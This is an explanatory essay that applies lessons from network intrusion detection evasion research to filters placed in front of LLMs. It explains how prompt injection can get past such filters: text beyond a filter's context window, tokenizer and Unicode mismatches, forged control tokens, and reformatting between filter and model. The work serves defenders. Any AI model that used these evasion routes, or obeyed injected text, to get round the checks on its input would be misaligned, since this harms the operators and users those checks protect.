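# What Network Intrusion Detection Evasion Research Teaches About LLM Input Filtering

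## How intrusion detection systems and LLM input filters work

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) reads copies of the traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. An input filter for a large language model (LLM) similarly inspects text from a user, a document or another program, and passes, changes or blocks it before the model reads it. Vendors often sell such filters as "guardrails".

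Researchers have studied how attacks evade network intrusion detection systems since Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, got attacks past all four commercial products they tested. LLM input filters are only a few years old, so their developers may be able to avoid mistakes already made in intrusion detection. How much they can learn from that work depends on how similar the two kinds of system are.

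### Packets, end systems and monitors

A computer sends a long message over a network as a series of packets, small units of data that each have a header and usually a payload. The header holds the addresses of the sender and receiver and a pair of port numbers, and the payload holds a slice of the message. The destination port determines which program on the receiving machine gets the data; web servers usually listen on port 80 or 443. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which web pages and email have long relied on, the header also contains a sequence number, which lets the receiver put the slices back in order if they arrive out of order.

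The end system is the machine that receives the traffic and acts on it, and any damage from an attack happens there. For an LLM filter, the counterpart is the protected model.

A NIDS normally sits elsewhere on the network. In the arrangement that Ptacek and Newsham describe, its network card runs in "promiscuous mode", picking up every passing packet regardless of its address. On many networks, a switch or a physical tap on the cable sends it copies of the packets. The NIDS then decodes the packets, works out which conversation each belongs to, and searches for suspicious activity. In 1998 most systems did this by looking for a fixed string in the data stream. A pattern like this, which marks traffic as a known attack, is called a signature. Some systems also build a profile of normal traffic and flag departures from it.

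Passive monitoring is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Vern Paxson had to look after several thousand machines under many different administrators, and he points out in *Bro* that he could add a monitor to the network without changing any of the machines. The disadvantage is that a NIDS has to predict what a packet will do from the packet itself, whereas software on the end system can find out from the operating system what the packet did.

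Alternatively, the device can sit in the traffic's path, so that every packet must pass through it. An in-path device can discard a packet before the end system receives it, which a passive monitor cannot reliably do. At best, a passive monitor can send its own packets to break off a connection. Passive sensors are nevertheless more common, according to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, a textbook excerpt, and they add no delay to the traffic.

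Placement also changes when the inspection happens. The open-source program Suricata can run in either position. In passive mode, according to Suricata's *IPS Concept*, it inspects TCP data only after the receiver has acknowledged it. In the path, it inspects new data immediately, together with earlier data where it can, in a window that slides along the stream. It therefore scans much of the same data repeatedly, which slows it down. Waiting for the acknowledgment gives a passive monitor some evidence of what reached the receiver, but by then it is too late to stop the data. An in-path device can stop the data, but has to do so before that evidence exists.

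### A rule, field by field

Snort is a free NIDS whose rule language has outlived several generations of the software, and Suricata uses a close relative of it. A harmless rule in this style might read:

```
alert tcp any any -> 10.1.1.0/24 80 (msg:"Web request mentions rule";
flow:to_server,established; content:"rule"; nocase; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

It raises an alarm whenever anyone sends the word "rule" to a web server on the local network. Everything before the parenthesis is the header. It starts with `alert`, the action the program takes on a match, followed by the protocol, `tcp`. The two `any`s match every source address and source port. The arrow gives the direction of travel. `10.1.1.0/24` is shorthand for the local network's block of 256 addresses, and `80` is the destination port.

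The parentheses hold the options. `msg` is the text the analyst reads when the alarm goes off, and it doesn't affect matching. `flow` restricts the rule to data going from client to server over an established connection. `content` is the string that must appear in the payload, and `nocase` makes the search ignore case. `sid` is the rule's identification number, and `rev` is its revision number.

A rule matches only if all its tests succeed. *Snort* (Roesch, 1999) explains that the program joins the tests with a logical AND and leaves the content search until last because that step takes the most computation. The header therefore narrows what the rule matches and lets the program skip searching most of the traffic for the word.

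Later versions of the rule language can match a pattern against one part of a message, such as the web address in a request. The program does this using a copy of the data, with packets combined and anomalies removed. Suricata's *Rules Format*, the guide to that program's rules, calls this copy "an interpretation" of the original data. Matching against an interpretation instead of the original data causes considerable trouble.

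The rule describes some bytes and where to look for them, without referring to harm or intent. Whoever wrote the rule decided before the traffic arrived that those bytes amount to an attack.

### From alarms to blocking

Paxson began work on Bro, an early research monitor, in 1995 and first presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 1998, with its source code publicly available. Bro's "event engine" reduces packets to events, such as a refused connection attempt, and scripts written for each site determine how to respond. Paxson assumed that attackers would eventually know the monitor's techniques, have its source code, and use both against it. He wrote that to ignore this was to build "a house of cards". He also preferred monitoring to blocking where possible. His laboratory did unclassified research, and a break-in there mostly meant lost time. The project was renamed Zeek in 2018.

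Roesch's paper on Snort followed in 1999. Snort was small (about 100 kilobytes, compressed), free and quick to adapt. Roesch reports that after one set of attacks on web servers was disclosed, rules to detect them were available within hours. A rule could make Snort ignore a packet, record it, or record it and raise an alarm, but Snort could not stop a packet.

Intrusion detection systems gained the ability to block traffic gradually. By 1998 most commercial systems already had some countermeasure, such as shutting down a connection or changing a router's filter list after an alarm. On 13 September 2004, Hewlett announced in *Snort 2.3 CVS branch, and new features* that Snort's development version now included an in-path mode whose rules could drop or reject traffic. The US standards agency NIST, in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), defined an intrusion prevention system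 as software that has all the capabilities of a detection system and can also attempt to stop incidents. NIST covered both types under one name because they had so much in common. Cisco's documentation for Snort 3 describes separate actions for discarding a single packet and for blocking that packet and the rest of its session.

The matching methods changed little as intrusion detection systems moved from passive monitoring to blocking, but false alarms that had once wasted an analyst's time now cut off people who were doing nothing wrong. An LLM input filter that blocks what it flags has this problem from its first day in use.

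### Tokens, prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model processes text as tokens, units that are often part of a word, rather than letter by letter or word by word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be a single token, while a rare name may take four or five. The model takes in the sequence of numbers, computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of those tokens to the end of the sequence, and repeats.

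Anything the model takes into account while it answers therefore has to be in that sequence. This matters most for agents, programs that let a model use tools such as a search engine or a mailbox. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database and reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the context for the next round. An ordinary program can take different inputs through separate interfaces, but in an agent they all end up in one context, with markers between them, and the model processes them as a single run of text.

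Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it somewhere the model will fetch it from, such as a web page or an email containing a sentence addressed to the assistant instead of the recipient. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on such attacks, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection.

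A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injections, and people use both terms loosely, but an injection works against the instructions of whoever is legitimately in charge of the application rather than against the model's training. It may ask for something the model would do in another setting, such as forwarding a message.

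An input filter can read the user's message, a retrieved document, or tool output, which is the text an agent receives from a tool. Which of these matters depends on whom the operator distrusts, and researchers disagree about this. Wang and colleagues treat the user's prompt as trusted, tool output as untrusted, and retrieved documents as something in between, since most researchers trust the database and a few do not. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested filters on a document-reading chatbot and made the user the attacker in every test.

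Both choices are reasonable. The user of a personal assistant is the likely victim of an attack, whereas a member of the public using a company's chatbot may well be the attacker. But a filter that reads only users' messages can't catch an indirect injection, because that text enters the loop after the user's message has passed the filter. Filtering tool output is harder, because the filter has to run again on every round, often on long texts in which nearly everything is harmless.

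### Four kinds of input filter

Gakh and Bahsi compared three open-source packages, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, which together contain all the main kinds of filter. Vigil and Rebuff were still early "alpha" software at the time. They tested the packages on 11,000 attack prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. All the attacks aimed to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, so the detection rates below may not hold for other kinds of attack.

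Among LLM input filters, string rules most resemble Snort. Vigil uses YARA, a rule format that malware analysts have long used to describe suspicious files. Vigil's rules contain patterns typical of known injections, and the scanner flags a prompt that matches at least one rule. Rebuff has a looser version, which compares parts of the prompt with a list of known attack phrases, scores the best match, and flags the prompt if the score is above 0.75. Neither tool has anything like the Snort header. A prompt has no port or protocol field to narrow the search, so detection depends on the pattern alone.

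Embedding similarity compares the meanings of texts rather than their strings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The operator computes and stores embeddings for a collection of known attacks. The filter then computes the embedding *a* of each new prompt and compares it with each nearby stored embedding *b*, usually by cosine similarity, *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Rebuff takes the highest similarity among the 20 nearest stored attacks. Vigil measures distance, roughly one minus the similarity, and flags the prompt if any stored attack is closer than its threshold. This method can match a paraphrase to a stored attack even when the two share hardly any words. It still relies on a collection of known attacks, so the question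 of how much that limits detection applies to embeddings as well as rules.

A trained classifier uses no such library at run time. Its developers train a small language model on examples that people have labeled as injections or as harmless. The model then gives any new text a score between 0 and 1, which the filter treats as the probability of an attack. The filter flags the text if the score passes a threshold, so its error rates depend on where that threshold is set. LLM Guard uses Protect AI's classifier deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2. With the threshold fixed at 0.92, LLM Guard flagged 99.9% of the attacks (its true-positive rate) and 12.7% of the harmless prompts (its false-positive rate). Vigil, with the same classifier and its recommended threshold of 0.98, flagged 98.6% of the attacks and 5.0% of the harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.999 lowered the false-positive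 rate to 1.4% and still caught 96.8% of the attacks.

The last kind of filter uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. Rebuff sends an OpenAI model an instruction to act as a security detector, a few worked examples, and the suspect text, and asks for only a number between 0 and 1. The default threshold is 0.9. The operator doesn't have to train a model and can change the filter by rewriting the instruction. Switching to a different judge model can also change the filter's behavior unintentionally. Gakh and Bahsi found that with GPT-3.5 as the judge, Rebuff caught 88.5% of the attacks but also flagged 48.8% of the harmless prompts. With GPT-4o and the same threshold, it flagged no harmless prompts but caught only 63.8% of the attacks. Both models are now old, so these figures don't indicate how well a judge performs today, but they do show how much the filter's behavior depends on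 a component that its operator may not control. Because the judge reads the suspect text as part of its own prompt, it is also vulnerable to the kind of attack it is meant to detect.

Developers combine these methods. By default, Vigil raises an alarm only when its string rules, embedding search and classifier all flag the same prompt, because any one of them may be wrong. Vigil and Rebuff also plant a random "canary" word in the system prompt and check whether it appears in the model's output, but this check happens after the model has processed the attack.

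### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from a NIDS failure applies to an LLM filter only if the filter shares the cause of that failure, not just its symptoms. Both systems stand between an attacker and the attacker's target, both may store known attacks, and both raise false alarms, but these similarities don't show that a result about one is true of the other.

SQL injection, an older attack, shows how the test works. Attackers typed database commands into web form fields, and badly written websites passed the text to the database, which ran it. Gakh and Bahsi call prompt injection conceptually the same, and they are right about the cause of the failure. In both attacks, instructions and data arrive through the same channel and the receiving system treats data as an instruction, so the warning from SQL injection also applies to prompt injection.

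The standard defense against SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, even though the two attacks look alike. Web developers dealt with SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's data separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. This works because a database language has a strict grammar that determines where the command ends. In a prompt, the instructions and the data are both ordinary human language. Gakh and Bahsi call the boundary between them "blurry", and models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear.

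Whether a lesson from NIDS research applies to LLM input filtering can also depend on the kind of filter. If a NIDS missed an attack because its pattern was too narrow, a YARA rule can clearly fail in the same way. A trained classifier can too if it has learned something equally narrow, but only experiments on classifiers can show whether it has.

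## When the filter and the protected system read the same input differently

A NIDS has to predict what the end system will do with each packet, and Ptacek and Newsham devote most of their paper to ways an attacker can make that prediction wrong.

Predicting how the end system will handle a packet is difficult even without an attacker. The monitor and the end system may run different software. They also receive the same packet at slightly different times, and in the meantime the end system may run out of memory and discard it. Packets also carry checksums, numbers computed from their contents so that the receiver can detect damage. Most operating systems discard a packet with a wrong checksum, but some older ones might accept it. To predict which will happen, the monitor needs information about the receiving machine that the packet does not contain. Ptacek and Newsham call a problem ambiguous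 when an important conclusion about a packet requires a second source of information.

### Insertion and evasion

A monitor can err by reading more than the end system does or by reading less. In insertion, it accepts a packet that the end system rejects. In evasion, it rejects a packet that the end system accepts. Ptacek and Newsham used "evasion" in this strict sense, but later writers often use it for any escape from detection.

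Their illustration is an attacker who sends the word ATTACK to the end system, one letter per packet:

| | End system reads | Monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | ATTACK | ATXTACK |
| Strict evasion | ATTACK | ATTCK |

In the insertion example, the attacker adds a packet containing an X, which only the monitor accepts. In the evasion example, the monitor discards the packet containing the second A. In both cases, the end system receives the whole word, but a monitor searching for "ATTACK" doesn't find it. The signature is correct and the search works as designed, but the monitor searches the wrong letters because it accepted or discarded the wrong packet.

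Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but can enable evasion. Let *E* be the set of packets that the end system accepts and *M* the set that the monitor accepts. Insertion is possible whenever *M* contains packets outside *E*, and strict evasion whenever *E* contains packets outside *M*. A stricter monitor has a smaller *M*, so it accepts fewer packets that the end system would reject, but an attacker can use any valid packet it discards by mistake for evasion. A more lenient monitor has the opposite problem. Preventing both attacks requires *M* to equal *E*, and a monitor that watches machines with different operating systems has a different *E* to match for each of them.

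Ptacek and Newsham considered evasion the worse of the two, because an attacker can conduct an entire session in packets that the monitor ignores.

### Four products and a control

Ptacek and Newsham tested RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR), a general monitoring engine that customers could program to work as a NIDS. In every test, they used the same web request for phf, a script that attackers were known to exploit to get into web servers. All four products recognized the request in ordinary traffic. The 27 tests differed in how the packets carried it.

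The request went to a real machine, which ran the FreeBSD operating system and a small program that printed whatever text it received. This machine served as the control. If it printed the whole request, the attack had arrived and the NIDS should have raised an alarm. If it didn't, there was no attack to report. Without the control, Ptacek and Newsham could only have compared each product with their own understanding of the protocol. A selection of the results shows how the products differed:

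| How the request traveled | Correct result | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary packet | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Fragments, in order | alarm | none | none | none | none |
| Packets with a wrong IP checksum | none | alarm | none | none | alarm |
| Packets with a wrong TCP checksum | none | alarm | alarm | none | alarm |
| Packets without a required flag | none | alarm | not tested | none | alarm |
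| Inside the packet that opens the connection | alarm | alarm | none | none | alarm |

None of the products detected the attack when it arrived in fragments, the smaller pieces a network can break a packet into. NFR could reassemble fragments, but it still failed to find the pattern in a TCP stream that arrived in them.

The last four rows show the problem with strictness. RealSecure and NFR accepted all three kinds of invalid packet and caught the attack in the opening packet. SessionWall-3, which Ptacek and Newsham thought the strictest of the four, ignored all the invalid packets but missed the attack in the opening packet. NetRanger accepted at least one kind of invalid packet and also missed that attack. None of the products got all four rows right, though four products are too few to establish a rule.

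Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely elude every product they tested. They warned readers not to treat the number of failed tests as a score, since a single bug could cause several failures. They also could run only some of the tests on NetRanger because they had to borrow access to it. The products are long obsolete, but the method is still useful because anyone can send the same input to a filter and to the system it protects and compare how each interprets it.

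### Three causes of ambiguity

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, trace the ambiguities that attackers exploit to three causes.

One is incomplete analysis, where the NIDS doesn't handle something the protocol allows. A monitor that doesn't reassemble fragments has this problem, and so does one that reassembles them only when they arrive in order.

The end system's behavior may also be unknown. Operating systems treat the same packets differently, partly because internet protocol specifications don't always cover unusual conditions. If two fragments overlap and their contents differ, some systems keep the data that arrived first and others don't. A monitor that can't identify the receiving system can't determine which version that system will use.

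The remaining cause is that the monitor lacks information about the rest of a packet's route. Every packet carries a counter that each router reduces by one, and the packet is discarded when the counter reaches zero. A monitor partway along the route may therefore read a packet that will never arrive, and it can't detect this without the number of routers ahead.

Careful programming can in principle remove incomplete analysis, but not the other two causes, because the facts needed to resolve them are not in the traffic. Of the nine ambiguities that Ptacek and Newsham list, six depend on the destination's operating system, one on its configuration, and two on the layout of the network. An operator with a reliable inventory of machines and routes could resolve many of these, but would have to keep it accurate for every machine. An attacker needs to understand only the machine under attack,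 and can learn about it by probing.

Handley and colleagues identify two problems with having the monitor raise an alarm whenever traffic is odd enough to exploit an ambiguity. The alarm shows only that an attack may be in progress, not which one. Real networks also carry a good deal of strange but harmless traffic, which Paxson called "crud", and this would set off the alarm too.

All three causes exist for language models, but the operator of an LLM application has an advantage over Paxson, whose monitor watched machines that other people ran. The operator usually chooses the filter, the model and the software that connects them, and can often find out exactly what the model received.

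### Filters with shorter context windows

An LLM filter's analysis is incomplete if the filter stops reading before the model does. Every language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and a small classifier's window is often much shorter than that of the model it protects. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors as their documentation specified. The detectors' windows ranged from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and most of the detectors discarded whatever didn't fit. If the protected model reads the discarded part, the result is strict evasion in the 1998 sense. Any long email thread can produce this mismatch, even without an attacker.

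Inputs longer than these windows are common. An academic paper can exceed 10,000 tokens (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *LongPIBench*), and records of an agent's actions can be longer. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of models that audit an agent's next action, the median record was 20,000 tokens for one coding agent and 22,000 for another. One of the auditors, AgentDoG, removes the middle of any prompt longer than 15,360 tokens. This affected 17.3% of the prompts from the first agent and 42.2% of those from the second. AgentDoG's accuracy was close to chance, and the missing text probably contributed, though the study does not establish that it was the cause.

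Commercial filters also limit input length. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a detector of the same name that reads 512 tokens. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a maximum of 10,000 characters per prompt for the Prompt Shields filter. An older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for prompt-injection detection in the Model Armor filter, and the current documentation gives 65,536.

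For the operator, the limit may matter less than what the filter returns when an input exceeds it. Google warned on the older page that beyond the limit "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned." An application therefore couldn't distinguish a harmless prompt from one that the filter had read only in part. When the filter finds nothing, Model Armor now returns "NO_MATCH_FOUND" only if the input was within the limit, and "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" if it was over. This helps only if the application treats the two results differently. Software that lets everything through unless the filter reports a match will behave as it did before.

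A filter can also fail to return a verdict on a short input. Reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer, can run out of output tokens before they give a score. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) limited three such models to 16 tokens when using them as monitors, and none of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts. If the surrounding software converts an empty answer into a default score, the operator sees a score for a text that no model has assessed. Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a failure.

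Meta recommends splitting long prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This ensures that the filter reads the whole prompt, but it also makes false alarms more likely. An input of 20,000 tokens makes 40 segments of up to 512 tokens. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless input this long is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but it will usually be well above 1%.

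Segment length can also affect the filter's verdict. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) measured this with passages from the middle of contracts, scored at 24 lengths starting from two tokens. Most of the filters rarely flagged the passages at any length, but two flagged nearly everything once a passage reached 16 to 24 tokens. The flagging rate for an early version of Prompt Guard fell by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. An operator who chooses a segment length without testing it may change the filter's error rate without realizing it.

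A longer window does not fully solve the problem either. The embedding filter in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) could read every test prompt in full, including the longest, at 6,459 tokens. But it reduced each prompt to a single list of numbers, and one unsafe sentence in a prompt of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens had little influence on that list.

Liu, Jia and colleagues tried nine detectors on long documents. Two missed every attack in all four tasks, and two others flagged every harmless document. Short windows may explain some of the misses. Adding harmless text also changed the results, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the extra text diluted the signal or the attack's position mattered.

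### Different tokenizers and character encodings

Even if the filter and the model receive the same characters, they may split them into different tokens. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Tokenizers built from different text can therefore split the same word differently, for example into one token for the model and four for the filter.

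Google's documentation puts a token at about four characters. At that rate, Microsoft's limit of 10,000 characters is about 2,500 tokens of English, nearly five times what Prompt Guard 2 can process at once. The conversion is less reliable for other languages, whose characters often take more bytes. An operator who measures a text with the protected model's tokenizer, or by counting characters, may wrongly conclude that it fits the filter's window. Counting with the filter's own tokenizer fixes this engineering mistake.

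It is harder to say how much the choice of tokens affects what a model understands. Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) by keeping the text fixed and changing the tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary allows many other splits. The word "cat" could be one token, or "c" and "at", or three single letters, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the text. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 20 benchmarks with the questions split at random, and then into single characters. The models had not seen such splits in training.

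Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance when text was split into tokens at random and 90.8% when each character was its own token. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The models that scored highest with normal tokenization also lost the least. Performance generally fell as the number of tokens rose relative to normal tokenization.

These figures show that how well a model interprets text depends only loosely on how the text is split into tokens, though they don't measure an attack, because someone who types text into an application cannot choose how the tokenizer splits it. Giving the filter the model's tokenizer would remove one mismatch but could leave a larger one, since the filter may interpret the text less well than the model does. The detectors in Liu's study had between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, while even the small models that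 Zheng and colleagues tested had at least seven billion. Studies of misspelled text support this. According to the review in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), earlier neural models did much worse on corrupted text, whereas GPT-4 came close to human tolerance for misspellings.

Meta changed how *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* and the larger version of the model split text, so that unusual spacing and fragmented tokens would be less likely to mislead them.

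Character encoding can also cause a mismatch. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one way to write what a person would read as the same text. Some tokenizers convert these variants to a standard form before splitting the text, and others don't. A rule that searches the original text for a string can therefore miss it if the string appears only after the model's tokenizer converts the text.

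The most serious known mismatch of this kind involves control tokens, the reserved tokens that chat models use to mark where each turn starts and where tool results begin and end. Only the application's own software should be able to produce them. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 chat tokenizers from openly available models and found that every one could produce a control token from plain text in a user's message. Of the 16,415 altered spellings of control strings they tried, 27.3% still produced a control token. A filter with a different tokenizer may read such text as a few odd words and punctuation marks, while the model reads it as the start of a new turn.

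Tokenizer software usually has a setting meant to prevent this. It applies only to tokens the model's developer has declared special, and developers often leave out the markers for tool calls and reasoning. With the setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still exposed. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), a separate survey of 400 models, found that 64% had tool markers the setting did not cover.

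Yang and colleagues propose a complete fix for control tokens. They change the tokenizer so that no text in a message can produce one, and the application inserts the tokens directly. There are few control tokens and the developer knows all of them, so the developer can guarantee that this works. For this narrow part of the input, an LLM operator is in a better position than a network administrator was in 1998.

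### Text that changes on the way to the model

An LLM application has something like a network path between the filter and the model. A chat template wraps each message in markers. An agent framework converts tool output into a labeled text format such as YAML or JSON. The application may also drop the oldest messages from a long conversation.

Liu encountered this while preparing test data from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in an agent's tool outputs. Liu couldn't label each output as clean or injected simply by searching for the planted text, because AgentDojo converts tool outputs to YAML, which changes the line breaks in longer passages. Liu instead ran the same tool calls with and without the attack and compared the outputs. The string search failed even though Liu knew exactly what to look for and nobody was trying to hide it. A string rule written for the original text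 could fail for the same reason.

Formatting also affects classifiers. The detector PIGuard wrongly flagged 20.0% of harmless AgentDojo outputs in their YAML form. When Liu removed the YAML labels and kept only the values, this fell to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught hardly changed. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of the text. Using the correct label for tool output instead of a generic one cut its false-positive rate on a second benchmark from 85.6% to 4.4%. Both changes affect how the application presents text to the filter, and an operator may not realize they matter.

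If the application drops or shortens text after the filter has read it, the result is insertion, where the filter bases its verdict partly on text that the model never receives. Harmless text in a document could lower the filter's score and then be removed before the document reaches the model.

A network monitor can't follow each packet to its destination, but an LLM operator can often do the equivalent by recording the final prompt and checking that the filter reads the same content. One way to make the two match is to run the filter after all the formatting, although the filter then also reads the template's markers and may not have been trained on such text. The operator has less control if another company hosts the model, since that company's servers may apply the template and the operator sees only the text it sends. The path from the filter to the model is then unknown, as Handley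 and colleagues described for network monitors.

### No list of what a model accepts

LLM operators are better off than intrusion detection operators in the ways discussed so far, because they can measure context windows, inspect tokenizers and record final prompts. But unknown end-system behavior is a bigger problem for them.

Network protocol specifications are incomplete, and operating systems depart from them, but people can still read an operating system's code. Ptacek and Newsham went through FreeBSD's source code and listed the places where it discards an incoming packet. They found eleven in the main routine and twelve more in the code that handles optional header fields. A careful programmer could make *M* very close to *E* for that version of FreeBSD.

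Nobody can make such a list for a language model, because a model has no rule that rejects badly formed text. It computes a continuation for whatever tokens it receives, and often recovers the intended meaning from text that is misspelled, oddly divided or badly formatted. The robustness that Zheng and colleagues measured appeared during instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests, though it was not a design goal. Before that stage, models given oddly split text tended to produce misspelled nonsense, sometimes with signs that they had understood the question.

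Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their own fix on five models. The fix kept control tokens out of the attacker's reach in every test, but the success rate of a forged conversation turn fell only from 99.9% to 92.8%, because the models also responded to text that merely looked like a turn boundary. The fix worked better when the system prompt told the model to treat the user's message as data, with the success rate falling from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral-3-8B.

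Using the protected model as its own filter would be the closest equivalent of a monitor that runs the end system's own code, and it would make the difference in reading ability much smaller. The match would still be imperfect, because the model would receive the text inside a different prompt with a different task. This approach also takes a lot of compute, and a model that understands a text may still fail to recognize an attack in it. Liu tested two general-purpose models with seven and eight billion parameters as judges, and on both agent benchmarks they caught fewer attacks than the best of the small dedicated detectors.

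A filter could instead treat unusual text as suspicious. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a way to do this that takes little compute. Ordinary tokenizers split disguised text into many short tokens, so a low number of characters per token is a warning sign even if the filter can't decode the text. Both objections that Handley and colleagues raised about odd traffic apply here. The measure detects unusual text but doesn't identify the instructions in it, and harmless text can be unusual too. Computer code, rare names and languages that were scarce in the tokenizer's training text may all split into short tokens. A filter that blocks such text also rejects legitimate input.

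An operator can test for mismatches as Ptacek and Newsham did, using the real model as the control, and fix any that turn up. These tests can't rule out other mismatches, and the results apply only to the model tested. If stronger models tolerate more damage, as they did among the three in Zheng and colleagues' study, replacing the protected model with a better one can create new mismatches even if the filter hasn't changed.

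## Attacks spread over several packets or messages

A monitor that searches each packet separately can miss an attack whose signature is spread over two packets, even if it accepts exactly the packets the end system accepts. *Evasion Techniques* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) gives a simple example in which the signature is `/bin/sh`, the location of a program that runs typed commands on Unix machines. The attacker sends `/bin` in one packet and `/sh` in the next. Neither packet contains the signature, but the end system joins them before any program reads the data.

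### How the pieces fit together

Splitting happens at two levels. A network may break up a packet that is too large for the next link on its route. Each fragment carries the packet's identification number, an offset giving its data's position in the original packet, and a flag that shows whether more fragments follow. The receiver collects the fragments with the same number, copies each one's data to its offset, and passes the packet on once it has the last fragment and no gaps remain. Ptacek and Newsham warn that programmers easily get this wrong. Fragments usually arrive in order, so a monitor may rely on that order, or may start reassembling when the last fragment arrives, even if earlier ones are still on their way.

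TCP does something similar for a whole stream of data. Its packets are called segments, and each has a sequence number that gives the position of its first byte in the stream. Suppose the receiver expects byte 1,000 next. The text `/bin` fills bytes 1,000 to 1,003, and `/sh` fills bytes 1,004 to 1,006. If `/sh` arrives first, its sequence number shows that four bytes are missing, so the receiver holds it until they arrive. If those bytes were lost, the sender gets no acknowledgment for them and sends them again.

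A monitor can read the same sequence numbers and rebuild the same stream. Some early products ignored these numbers and joined the data in order of arrival. Ptacek and Newsham point out that this fails even on ordinary traffic, because a later segment can overtake an earlier one when the route between two machines gets shorter.

Unlike the receiver, even a monitor that uses sequence numbers can't ask for a segment it has missed, and it can't easily tell a lost segment from a late one. Segments may also overlap, which causes the same ambiguity as overlapping fragments. The reassembly code in 4.4BSD, a version of Unix, is more than 2,000 lines long, and Ptacek and Newsham rank it among the most complicated code in the system's network software.

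### Memory for every connection

To reassemble traffic, a monitor has to store the addresses and ports of both machines in each connection, the next sequence number in each direction, and how much data each side can accept. It also has to store any data that arrives ahead of a missing segment. In TCP's original design, a receiver can accept up to 65,535 bytes at a time. Reserving that much for each of 100,000 connections would take more than 6 gigabytes of memory for one direction of traffic. Most connections need far less because most segments arrive in order, but an attacker can deliberately send segments out of order.

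The monitor also has to determine when a connection begins. A TCP connection opens with a three-way handshake, in which the client asks to connect, the server agrees and the client confirms. During the handshake, they exchange their starting sequence numbers. A monitor that follows only connections whose handshake it has observed can't read those that were already open when it started or whose handshake it missed because it was busy. If it instead takes its starting point from the first data it receives, it covers more connections but may accept data that belongs to no real connection.

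Attackers can exploit both policies with forged packets that make the monitor track the wrong sequence numbers and discard the real data as invalid. Ptacek and Newsham found problems with every straightforward method, but they considered the server's handshake reply the more reliable evidence, provided that the network's own filters block outside packets forged to look internal.

Deciding when to discard the record of a connection is just as hard. TCP has messages that close a connection, but an attacker may be able to forge one, and machines can crash without sending any. An open connection can also stay idle indefinitely, so the monitor has to discard the records of such connections after a while or its memory will fill up. In the attack that Ptacek and Newsham call "Sneakers", after the film, the attacker waits between packets until the monitor has discarded the record. Keeping a record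 too long also causes errors. If the same two machines open a new connection with the same ports, the monitor will check the new packets against the old sequence numbers.

### Products that reassembled, but not completely

Fourteen years after Ptacek and Newsham's tests, Cheng and colleagues tried similar techniques on Snort and two commercial intrusion prevention systems, whose results they anonymized. They used a real exploit against a mail server and checked whether it still worked on arrival. All three systems caught the attack when it arrived in IP fragments, which none of the four products tested in 1998 had done. The systems also handled wrong checksums, packets out of order and packets that would expire before reaching the server.

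Both commercial systems and Snort still missed the attack when it arrived in small enough TCP segments. The largest segments that evaded detection were 91 bytes for one commercial system, 357 bytes for the other and 2 bytes for Snort.

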